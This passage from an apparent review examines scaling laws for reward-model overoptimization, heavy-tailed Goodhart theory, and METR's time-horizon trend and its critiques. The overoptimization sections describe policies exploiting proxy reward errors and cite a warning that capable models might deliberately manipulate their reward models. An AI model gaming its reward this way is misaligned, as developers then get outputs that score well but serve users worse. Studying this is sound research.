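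Gao and colleagues chose both forms by experimenting with the curves they had collected. They settled on the best-of-n form when they had data only up to n = 1,000, so their later experiment with n up to 60,000 was a proper held-out test, and the extrapolated curves fit well.

The extrapolation was short in terms of d, which grew only from 2.4 to 3.2 as n grew sixtyfold. A baseline that assumed no change after n = 1,000 would have been wrong by 0.09 with the example coefficients and by 0.50 for a worse proxy with β = 0.3, so the weaker proxies provided the harder test.

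The evidence for the reinforcement learning law is weaker. The team fitted its coefficients to the low-KL part of each curve and extrapolated to the rest, but they had already seen the full curves when they chose the law's form. They had tried d(α − β ln(1 + d)), which extrapolated substantially worse, and d(α − βd^γ), whose best fits had small values of γ. This second form is the best-of-n law when γ = 1, and it can approximate the logarithmic law as γ approaches zero. The two laws therefore amount to one family with a third coefficient, γ, which the team fixed after looking at the data.

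Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the logarithmic law also fails near the start, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. They found no satisfactory equation for the proxy score, the only score a developer can easily monitor during training.

### Estimating the peak beforehand

For best-of-n sampling, α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, following roughly logarithmic trends. For reinforcement learning, the team could use the same α for every proxy and vary only β, which was smaller for larger proxies. Sharing α implies that every proxy produces the same gold score, α, at exactly 1 nat, because ln 1 = 0. The equation also implies that smaller proxies do better than larger ones below 1 nat, which is implausible and another sign that the equation fails in that range.

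Such trends let a researcher predict the peak for an untested proxy size. However, the team excluded its two smallest proxies, which were barely better than chance and did not follow the trend. The coefficients also varied less cleanly with the amount of training data than with proxy size.

These forecasts also require gold scores for other proxies, preferably from runs that went past their peaks. A developer with only human raters would have to estimate β from the early part of the curve, where β has little effect. In the best-of-n example, the gold score at n = 4 is 0.80 from the α term minus 0.13 from the β term. Estimating β to within 10% requires measuring the gold score to within 0.013. That would take about 6,000 independent ratings, even if α were known exactly and raters never made mistakes.

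Gao and colleagues also predicted that training a new reward model on fresh data in each of k rounds should raise the final gold score by β·d·ln k, assuming that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated training with a simulated gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. This is only mild evidence against the formula, because ln k also grows more slowly as k increases. The results seem to be stronger evidence against the assumption of constant coefficients, since the reward models became more accurate with each round.

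### The same curve without a reward model

Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used three of these methods to train language models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts. They varied how strongly training penalised KL divergence, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries rose and then fell as the divergence grew. In many runs, this win rate peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

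The logarithmic law fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n form with an optional constant, fitted about as well as the law. The data therefore can't distinguish between the two forms that Gao's team had assigned to different methods. This is probably partly due to noise, since a win rate near 50% on the 256 test prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. As with the Chinchilla formula, curves that fit equally well within the range of the data can diverge beyond it.

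*RePO* (2025) replaced d with the implicit reward margin, which measures how strongly the language model favours the preferred response in a pair. The logarithmic equation still fitted the win rates well. An equation with two free coefficients can evidently describe many single-peaked curves, so a good fit is weak evidence that KL divergence plays a special role.

### Why quality might fall

The simplest theory of Goodhart's law treats the proxy score as the gold score plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold score rises in proportion to the proxy score, with a slope of

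Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the gold score and the proxy's error have equal variances, then on average half of any rise in the proxy score reflects a rise in the gold score. This explains why responses that the proxy rates highly disappoint people, but under this theory the gold score can never fall as the proxy score rises.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They interpret β as a measure of this effect, which is plausible, but they did not derive either equation from it. They also warn that the laws may no longer hold if a language model becomes capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately.

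Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a lot depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of values above t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the optimized model gives responses with a proxy score of t a fraction c/t of the time, and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average proxy score by about c. If the starting model produces such responses with probability q, the KL divergence is about

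(c/t) · ln((c/t)/q)

If c = 10 and the tail is heavy (q = 1/t³), the KL divergence is 0.16 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. The language model can therefore gain 10 points of proxy score while hardly changing, and if the extreme scores are errors, its true quality stays the same. If the tail is light (q = e^(−t)), the KL divergence is about 10 nats at both values of t. A KL penalty can prevent this exploitation only if the tail is light.

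Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises quality without limit. Neither theorem produces the curve that Gao's team measured, in which quality rises substantially and then falls. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption is probably false in practice.

The theory does identify something developers can measure before optimizing, namely how heavy the tails of the reward distribution are. In the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, most of the evidence pointed to light tails. A search for token sequences with extreme scores gave similar evidence. Producing the best sequence found 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The catastrophic case therefore seems unlikely for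 these reward models, though future ones could have heavier tails.

### Newer models and real human ratings

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a reason for the square root in the laws. If the gold scores of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then for any t > 0, a policy with KL divergence K can gain at most

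K/t + t·σ²/2

With the best choice of t, this limit becomes σ√(2K). They proved a similar limit in terms of M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, so the achievable gain grows roughly as √(ln M). This addresses the dependence on data that Gao's team had been unable to describe cleanly.

They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a + b√(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for a form that grows with √M. But a + b·ln M explained 99.0%, and over this range the curves for √(ln M) and ln M differ by at most 4% of the total rise when matched at both ends. The √(ln M) form fit significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. The result is good evidence that extra comparisons bring slowly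 diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact form. The theorem bounds the gain from above and does not describe the fall after the peak.

The fall in gold score keeps appearing in new settings. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained with rubrics (lists of criteria) as its reward. On a set of medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. Quantitative claims about the fall are harder to establish. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits six coefficients to 16 configurations and cautions that the close fit does not establish a universal law. It does not use its earlier KL curves as evidence because the data processing could not be fully reconstructed.

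Most of these experiments use another AI model as the judge. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses GPT-4o, explaining that human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide scores during training.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, did use human ratings. They considered a fixed set of texts and gradually gave more weight to those with high proxy scores. For small KL divergence, they proved that the average human rating rises by approximately

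A·√KL + B·KL

This is the best-of-n law with A = α and B = −β, but here both coefficients can be calculated before any optimization. Let J be a text's human rating minus the average, and Z its proxy score in standard deviations from the mean. Then

A = √2·E[J·Z] and B = E[J·Z²] − (2/3)·E[J·Z]·E[Z³]

where E means the average over the texts. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, multiplied by the standard deviation of the human ratings. If the two kinds of rating are jointly normal, B is zero and the curve does not bend, which matches the simple noise theory.

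The team estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and forecast the gain on the other 70%. The table shows the average errors at a KL divergence of 0.10, with each row in its own units.

| Texts | Average gain | Error with A and B | Error with A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human proxy | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o as proxy | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
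| Stories | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

These held-out tests show that a modest number of human ratings is enough to predict the effect of gentle optimization. But a more flexible curve fitted to the same ratings did about equally well. Almost any smooth curve also looks like A·d + B·d² close to its starting point, so it is not surprising that this form fits there. Gao's best-of-n law is a stronger claim, that two terms are enough up to 10 nats.

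The human ratings can't test that claim, because the forecasts stop at a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, and even choosing the better of two responses usually produces a divergence of about 0.19 nats. Choi and colleagues caution that a negative B shows only that the gains are starting to slow, not that quality will eventually fall. When they trained a language model by direct preference optimization and scored it with a separate reward model, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would achieve at the same KL divergence.

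## METR's time horizon and its doubling time

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the most widely quoted trend line about language models. It covers years of model releases, whereas Gao's equations describe a single training run. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A language model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

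METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because AI agents seem to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long a language model works alone. The model usually works several times faster on such tasks.

### From pass rates to a trend line

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR measures a task's length by paying professionals to do it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

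Each language model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the language model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β), which is 15 minutes here and would be 30 minutes if β were 2.

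In a separate step, METR plots the logarithm of h against each language model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. In its original paper, METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### Is the exponential built in?

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, claimed that the exponential trend in METR's time horizons "pops out almost tautologically from the logistic fit assumption". The essay used only each language model's overall accuracy, assumed β = 0.7 for all of them, and calculated the horizon that would produce that accuracy on METR's mix of tasks. These horizons followed the same exponential trend, although the calculation ignored which tasks each model had solved.

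Some algebra shows why this works. Suppose that tasks are spread evenly in log length from 1 minute to 16 hours. That is 960 minutes, or 9.9 doublings. If a language model solves every task shorter than h minutes and none that are longer, then

accuracy = log₂(h)/9.9 and h = 2^(9.9 × accuracy)

An increase of ten percentage points in accuracy therefore almost exactly doubles the horizon. If accuracy rises by that much every six months, the horizon's doubling time is about six months. The table compares this sharp cut-off with a logistic curve that has β = 1.

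| Horizon | Accuracy with a sharp cut-off | Accuracy with a logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 39% | 40% |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 59% |
| 2 hours | 70% | 68% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 77% |
| 8 hours | 90% | 84% |
| 16 hours | 100% | 90% |
| 32 hours | | 94% |

The two columns agree in the middle of the range but differ near the top, where the logistic curve puts only four points between horizons of 16 and 32 hours. If accuracy kept rising at a steady rate, the horizon's growth would seem to accelerate as the suite ran out of hard tasks.

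METR's real suite runs from one second to more than 20 hours, or about 16 doublings. If the tasks were evenly spaced across that range, ten percentage points of accuracy would be worth about 1.6 doublings. One commenter on the essay noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, and that Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. Even spacing would give ratios of 1.7 and 2.7. The commenter added that a chart of accuracy would have let sceptics complain that a year of huge investment had raised accuracy by only ten points.

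For a single language model, the horizon is mostly a conversion of accuracy into other units, much like capability density. But the spacing of METR's tasks doesn't make the horizon grow exponentially. It only determines whether accuracy looks linear. If METR had instead spread its tasks evenly in minutes, from zero to 16 hours, and each language model solved every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, models with horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours would have scored 6%, 13%, 25% and 50%. Accuracy would have roughly doubled at each step, and the horizons would have been the same.

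A METR employee, speaking personally, replied to the essay by fitting a crude straight line to success against log length instead of a logistic curve, and found that horizons still grew exponentially. The employee attributed the trend to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a log scale, raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate, and language models consistently doing worse on longer tasks. Another commenter had estimated the horizons by local regression, which uses only tasks of similar length, and found a similar trend with wider error bars.

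The essay's author accepted that the logistic curve probably did not matter, and guessed that months without any gain in accuracy would have broken the trend. That could have happened. Slowing progress would also have shown up in the horizons. If successive gains in accuracy had been 10, 5 and 2.5 points, the horizon in the evenly spaced example would have grown by factors of 2, 1.4 and 1.2. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend.

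The trend's rate is more informative than its direction. According to the essay, METR mainly adds language models that seem likely to push the frontier, and a line through such models will almost always rise, as with the Densing law.

The claim that longer tasks are harder for language models also has predictive content, because it fails on some other sets of tasks. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a language model could do it, although price should roughly track an engineer's hours. On video-understanding tasks, METR found only a weak link between human time and model success.

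The essay also objected that the link between task length and success in METR's suite seemed to depend on very short tasks. The time humans took explained 83% of the variation in average success across the full suite (R² = 0.83), but commenters who left out the shortest group of tasks got 51%. A co-author of the METR paper replied that R² falls whenever the range of lengths shrinks. If every task took 47 minutes, length would explain none of the variation, however strong the relationship was over a wider range.

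METR did choose the unit. On a logarithmic axis, going from one minute to two counts as the same improvement as going from eight hours to sixteen. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a true interval scale, meaning one on which an extra unit always represents the same improvement. If so, the finding that horizons double every seven months can be solid even though the claim that capability grows exponentially depends partly on the choice of what to plot.

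### Few tasks and a stiff curve

The suite has always had few tasks near the best language models' horizons. In 2025 those horizons were between one and four hours, and METR's original data had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that took one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the curve down. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, so a developer could have lengthened the horizon considerably by training for such contests.

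By early 2026 the best language models were close to the limit of what the task suite could measure. A March 2026 research note by Alex Barry for METR examined how much the results then depended on the choice of analysis. It followed the discovery of a mistake in METR's software, which had maximised the fit minus a penalty on β². Such penalties are a standard technique, called regularization, for discouraging extreme coefficients, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent language models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

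Barry found that failures on very short tasks can distort the fitted curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, but language models occasionally fail them. A single failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success carries a heavy statistical penalty, so the fit flattens the whole curve to reduce the penalty. When Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

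Barry then tried about a dozen other ways to fit the curve. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, some gave less weight to extreme misses, and some assumed no particular shape. Under the reasonable ones, the 50% horizons of recent language models fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of related tasks at a time, refitted the curve and predicted the results on the missing family. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope β for every language model. Estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information. But with a shared β, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must have identical doubling times. A close match between the 50% and 80% trends is therefore weak evidence that horizons at higher levels of reliability follow the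 same trend.

Several quite different curves predicted success about equally well, so these data can't show how success actually depends on task length. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a collection of mathematical programming problems. It calls METR's logistic curve a convenient form rather than a description of how reasoning breaks down, and finds that another curve, in which success decays exponentially with human time, ranks language models similarly.

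The choice of tasks affects the horizon estimate more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that change came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR's published error bars account for the choice of tasks and often extend a factor of two in each direction. For Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

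### Errors in the human times

Those intervals don't account for errors in the human times, which are large. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many that METR overestimated, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. This inflates the horizons of the best language models.

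Barry estimated the effect of noise in the task times by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that the true 50% horizons of the best language models were about 30% lower, though Barry could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

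The trend is much less sensitive to these errors. If METR overestimates every task's length by the same factor, every horizon rises by that factor and the slope stays the same. Only errors that grow with task length can change the doubling time. Task lengths in the original suite spanned a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks were overestimated threefold and the shortest not at all, with the error growing steadily in between, the range would stretch to 14.9 doublings, and the measured doubling time would be about 11% too short.

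ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried uncertainty in the human completion times through METR's whole analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed far more, rising by 28–47% when failed human attempts, which METR ignores, were counted. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the slope of the trend.

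Measurement errors can distort the doubling time more over a short stretch of the trend than over the whole. The longest measured horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to about twelve in February 2026, or 3.6 doublings in 11 months. If METR had overestimated the length of only the longest tasks by a factor of three, the true rise would have been from one hour to four, and the doubling time would have been 5.5 months instead of three. Tom Cunningham raised this concern, according to a colleague who is a main author on METR's paper, because most of the longer tasks have no timed human successes. METR could therefore have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

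### Same past, different futures

Even perfectly measured time horizons would not determine which curve to fit to them. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's data with item response theory, a statistical method used in many standardised exams. The method jointly estimates an ability for every language model and a difficulty for every task. A task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, but tasks that take the same time can differ in difficulty.

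The reanalysis tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic curve accelerates, a power law can speed up or slow down, and an S-curve levels off. All four fitted about equally well. Three of them gave these dates for a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, a milestone that some forecasters use for the automation of programming:

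| Growth of ability | One month: average | One month: 95% interval | 125 years: average | 125 years: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |

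The S-curve almost never reached either. The reanalysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data did not affect the estimate of that date. The straight-line fit gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).

The score used to compare the four shapes is a poor guide to which one will extrapolate well. It measures how well each shape predicts individual left-out results from the rest, but a language model's other results already reveal most of what there is to know about its ability. A better test would leave out all results from the newest language models.

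A METR employee replied that the data went back to 2019, and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole period best. Adding the earlier language models to the reanalysis brought the four scores even closer together. With the older data included, the trend has a kink at about the point where the newer data begin, and no single smooth curve follows it well.

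Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive depend heavily on this choice. The METR author who relayed Cunningham's concern mentions a model from the AI Futures Project in which one coefficient sets how quickly successive doublings get easier. Changing this coefficient can move the forecast date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and METR's data provide little evidence about its value.

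### The dispute over 80% horizons

The reanalysis also claimed that METR overstated 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Suppose a language model has an 80% chance of completing a typical one-hour task, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that half of one-hour tasks are easier, with odds twelve times better, and half are harder, with odds twelve times worse. The model then succeeds on 98% of the easier tasks and 25% of the harder ones, an average of about 61%. Its 80% horizon is one hour for typical tasks but much shorter for tasks picked at random. At 50% the effect cancels out, because the same spread gives success rates of 92% and 8%, which still average 50%.

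GPT-5's results varied widely among tasks of similar length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. The reanalysis gave 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones. Its author thought METR's figure described typical tasks, but two people who work with METR disagreed. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so the hard tasks of each length already lower and flatten the curve. The author conceded misdescribing METR's method, but still doubted that a plain logistic curve captures the average over random tasks.

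The gap between 15 minutes and 0.8 still needs explaining. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, also for random tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent language models. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis counts errors in the human times as differences in difficulty. The reanalysis uses one number for all the scatter around the line relating length to difficulty, so a task whose length was badly estimated looks unusually easy or hard. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had timed human successes. This explanation is plausible, and it means that the 80% horizon depends on how much of the scatter comes from errors in the human times, which can't be determined from METR's public data.

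### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's logistic curve and the Bayesian reanalysis both assume that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption. They used 228 tasks and 26 language models, and replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f that can only rise:

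ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Here α is a language model's ability, while β and f are the same for all models. The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means half-hour tasks were hardly any harder for language models than two-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

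The flexible curve has more coefficients, so it was bound to fit the existing data at least as well. Nguyen and Fithian therefore divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. The flexible curve predicted better than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12 measures they used. So did a second version, which also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Much of the improvement came from language models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, as expected if the flat stretch is real. For some of these models, the new horizon fell outside METR's original 95% interval.

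They also found a problem with the assumption that repeated attempts are independent. If human time alone determined the chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task would have been all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, a language model's ability divided by β equals f(log₂ h), so its horizon h depends on the shape of f as well as on its ability. When they rescaled ability and plotted it, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons, and matched them more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's straight line therefore appears to track general ability across the whole suite, even though the chart expresses it in minutes.

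If f has flat stretches, steady growth in ability cannot produce steady growth in the horizon. Suppose f is only a fifth as steep between 2 and 30 minutes as elsewhere. If language models' ability grew at a constant rate, their horizon would go through the four doublings in that range five times as fast as through any others. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth seen so far, and they stress that it is entirely empirical, since release dates aren't used to fit the curves. But they see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than those in the suite. A flat stretch between, say, one week and one month would look like a sudden leap in capability.

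### The November 2026 update as a test

By spring 2026, METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with robustness checks and an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizon. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update added much longer tasks, put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

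This result can be compared with several earlier trends and forecasts. METR's first report gave the seven-month trend but added that the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* notes that this suggestion rested on six data points. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. The table extends METR's two trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in March 2025, and the 135-day trend from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025.

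| Source of the forecast | Date | 50% horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend, doubling every 7 months | March 2025 | 7 hours |
| METR's faster trend, doubling every 3 to 5 months | March 2025 | 16 to 100 hours |
| ryan_greenblatt's rate for 2025, doubling every 135 days | August 2025 | 24 hours |
| Cotra's median, with 20th and 80th percentiles | January 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) |
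| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 40 hours |

The long-run trend gave a forecast that was nearly six times too low. METR had emphasised this trend and used it to predict a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours in mid-2027. The faster trend's forecast succeeded, but its range was so wide that it ruled out little. Because METR had published both trends, a horizon of either 7 or 40 hours would have matched a forecast in the first report.

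Cotra's forecast is the fairest test, because it is a single distribution with a date. The result was at her 80th percentile with a few weeks of the year left. She had already written in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), that her forecast felt much too conservative, after METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 95% interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it would have been compatible with almost any of the forecasts in the table.

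The update is a held-out test in that the newest language models did not exist when these people made their forecasts. But METR had also changed the tasks. The METR author quoted earlier says METR mostly builds tasks that language models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, which could tilt a new suite towards the kind of work they are improving at fastest. Human times are also hardest to measure for the longest tasks. If the new task lengths are twice the true ones, the true horizon is about 20 hours, which is close to Cotra's median.

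For the same reasons, the update provides little evidence about whether growth is accelerating. A doubling time of 3.6 months is just below the 3.7 to 5.1 months that the Bayesian reanalysis had estimated for steady exponential growth. A small change in the mix of tasks could explain the difference.

### Horizons outside the suite

A horizon measured on one set of tasks may not apply to another. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for using a computer by looking at the screen. Its tasks are also tidier than most work, because a program must be able to score them. When METR judged the quality of the whole result instead, performance dropped substantially.

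*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google released about using AI in their own research. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. For the best language models in September 2026, the estimated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central figure for its own work, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. Naam also reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would imply.

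The comparison is strong evidence against reading the horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to an AI system. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because the 26.7 hours was extrapolated from a different index, not measured by METR. Such comparisons are also fragile at the 80% level. If one in five requests of every length is impossible as stated, a language model can succeed on at most 80% of them, and any mistake on the others would put it below that level.

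## A constant failure rate for AI agents

Most work needs a success rate well above 50%, so a company that wants to give tasks to an AI agent needs to know how the 50% horizon relates to the horizon at 80% or 99%. METR's logistic curve doesn't fix that relation, because its slope is adjustable. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) proposed a stricter curve with only one coefficient. Later analyses contradicted the curve, though not necessarily the mechanism Ord suggested for it.

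### The half-life model

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. A survival curve S(t) gives the share that has not failed by time t. The hazard rate is the rate of failure at time t among those that have lasted until then. Ord applied both ideas to METR's tasks, with t as the time a human needs for the task, and proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant. Success then halves with every additional T minutes of task length:

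S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

T is the 50% horizon, which Ord calls the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive atoms. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes has a 1.15% chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work, whether the first or the fiftieth.

To find the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p, set S(t) equal to p and solve:

t = T · log₂(1/p)

If an agent's failure rate is constant and it has a 50% chance of completing a task of length T, its chance of success must be 80% at length 0.32T, 99% at T/69 and 99.9% at T/693. The model has no parameter to fit other than T.

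If an agent fails at a constant rate, doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks should complete 64% of two-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks. The 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, should reach any given length 6.1 doublings after the 50% horizon does. If horizons keep doubling every seven months, METR's original rate, that lag is about three and a half years.

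### A chain of subtasks

Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one fails the whole task. If there are N subtasks and the agent completes each with independent probability q, it completes the task with probability q^N. When N is proportional to the time a human takes to do the task, this is the half-life curve.

The mechanism explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by repeating the process. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday. The mechanism also implies that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

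The initial evidence was thin. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's published charts for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's curves, with one fewer coefficient. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The model did not fit people. They completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, from which the model predicts a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

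METR's finding that 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate is also consistent with a constant hazard rate, but isn't evidence for it. Ord notes in the web version of the essay that dividing the hazard rate by the same factor at all times stretches a survival curve of any shape evenly, so all its horizons grow by the same factor.

### Hamilton's extra coefficient

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the standard next step up from a constant hazard rate. With T still the 50% point, it can be written as

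S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

The hazard rate is proportional to t^(κ−1). It is constant if κ is 1, which gives Ord's curve. It rises if κ is above 1, as it does for car parts that wear out, and falls if κ is below 1, as human mortality does after infancy.

Hamilton found κ below 1 for every language model tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. The task length at which the success rate is p is t = T·(log₂(1/p))^(1/κ), where T is the length at which the success rate is 50%, so small changes in κ greatly change the task length for 99% success.

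| κ | 80% point | 99% point | 99% point if T is one hour | Success at length 4T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ord) | 0.32T | 0.0145T | 52 seconds | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.28T | 0.0091T | 33 seconds | 9% |
| 0.7 | 0.20T | 0.0024T | 9 seconds | 16% |
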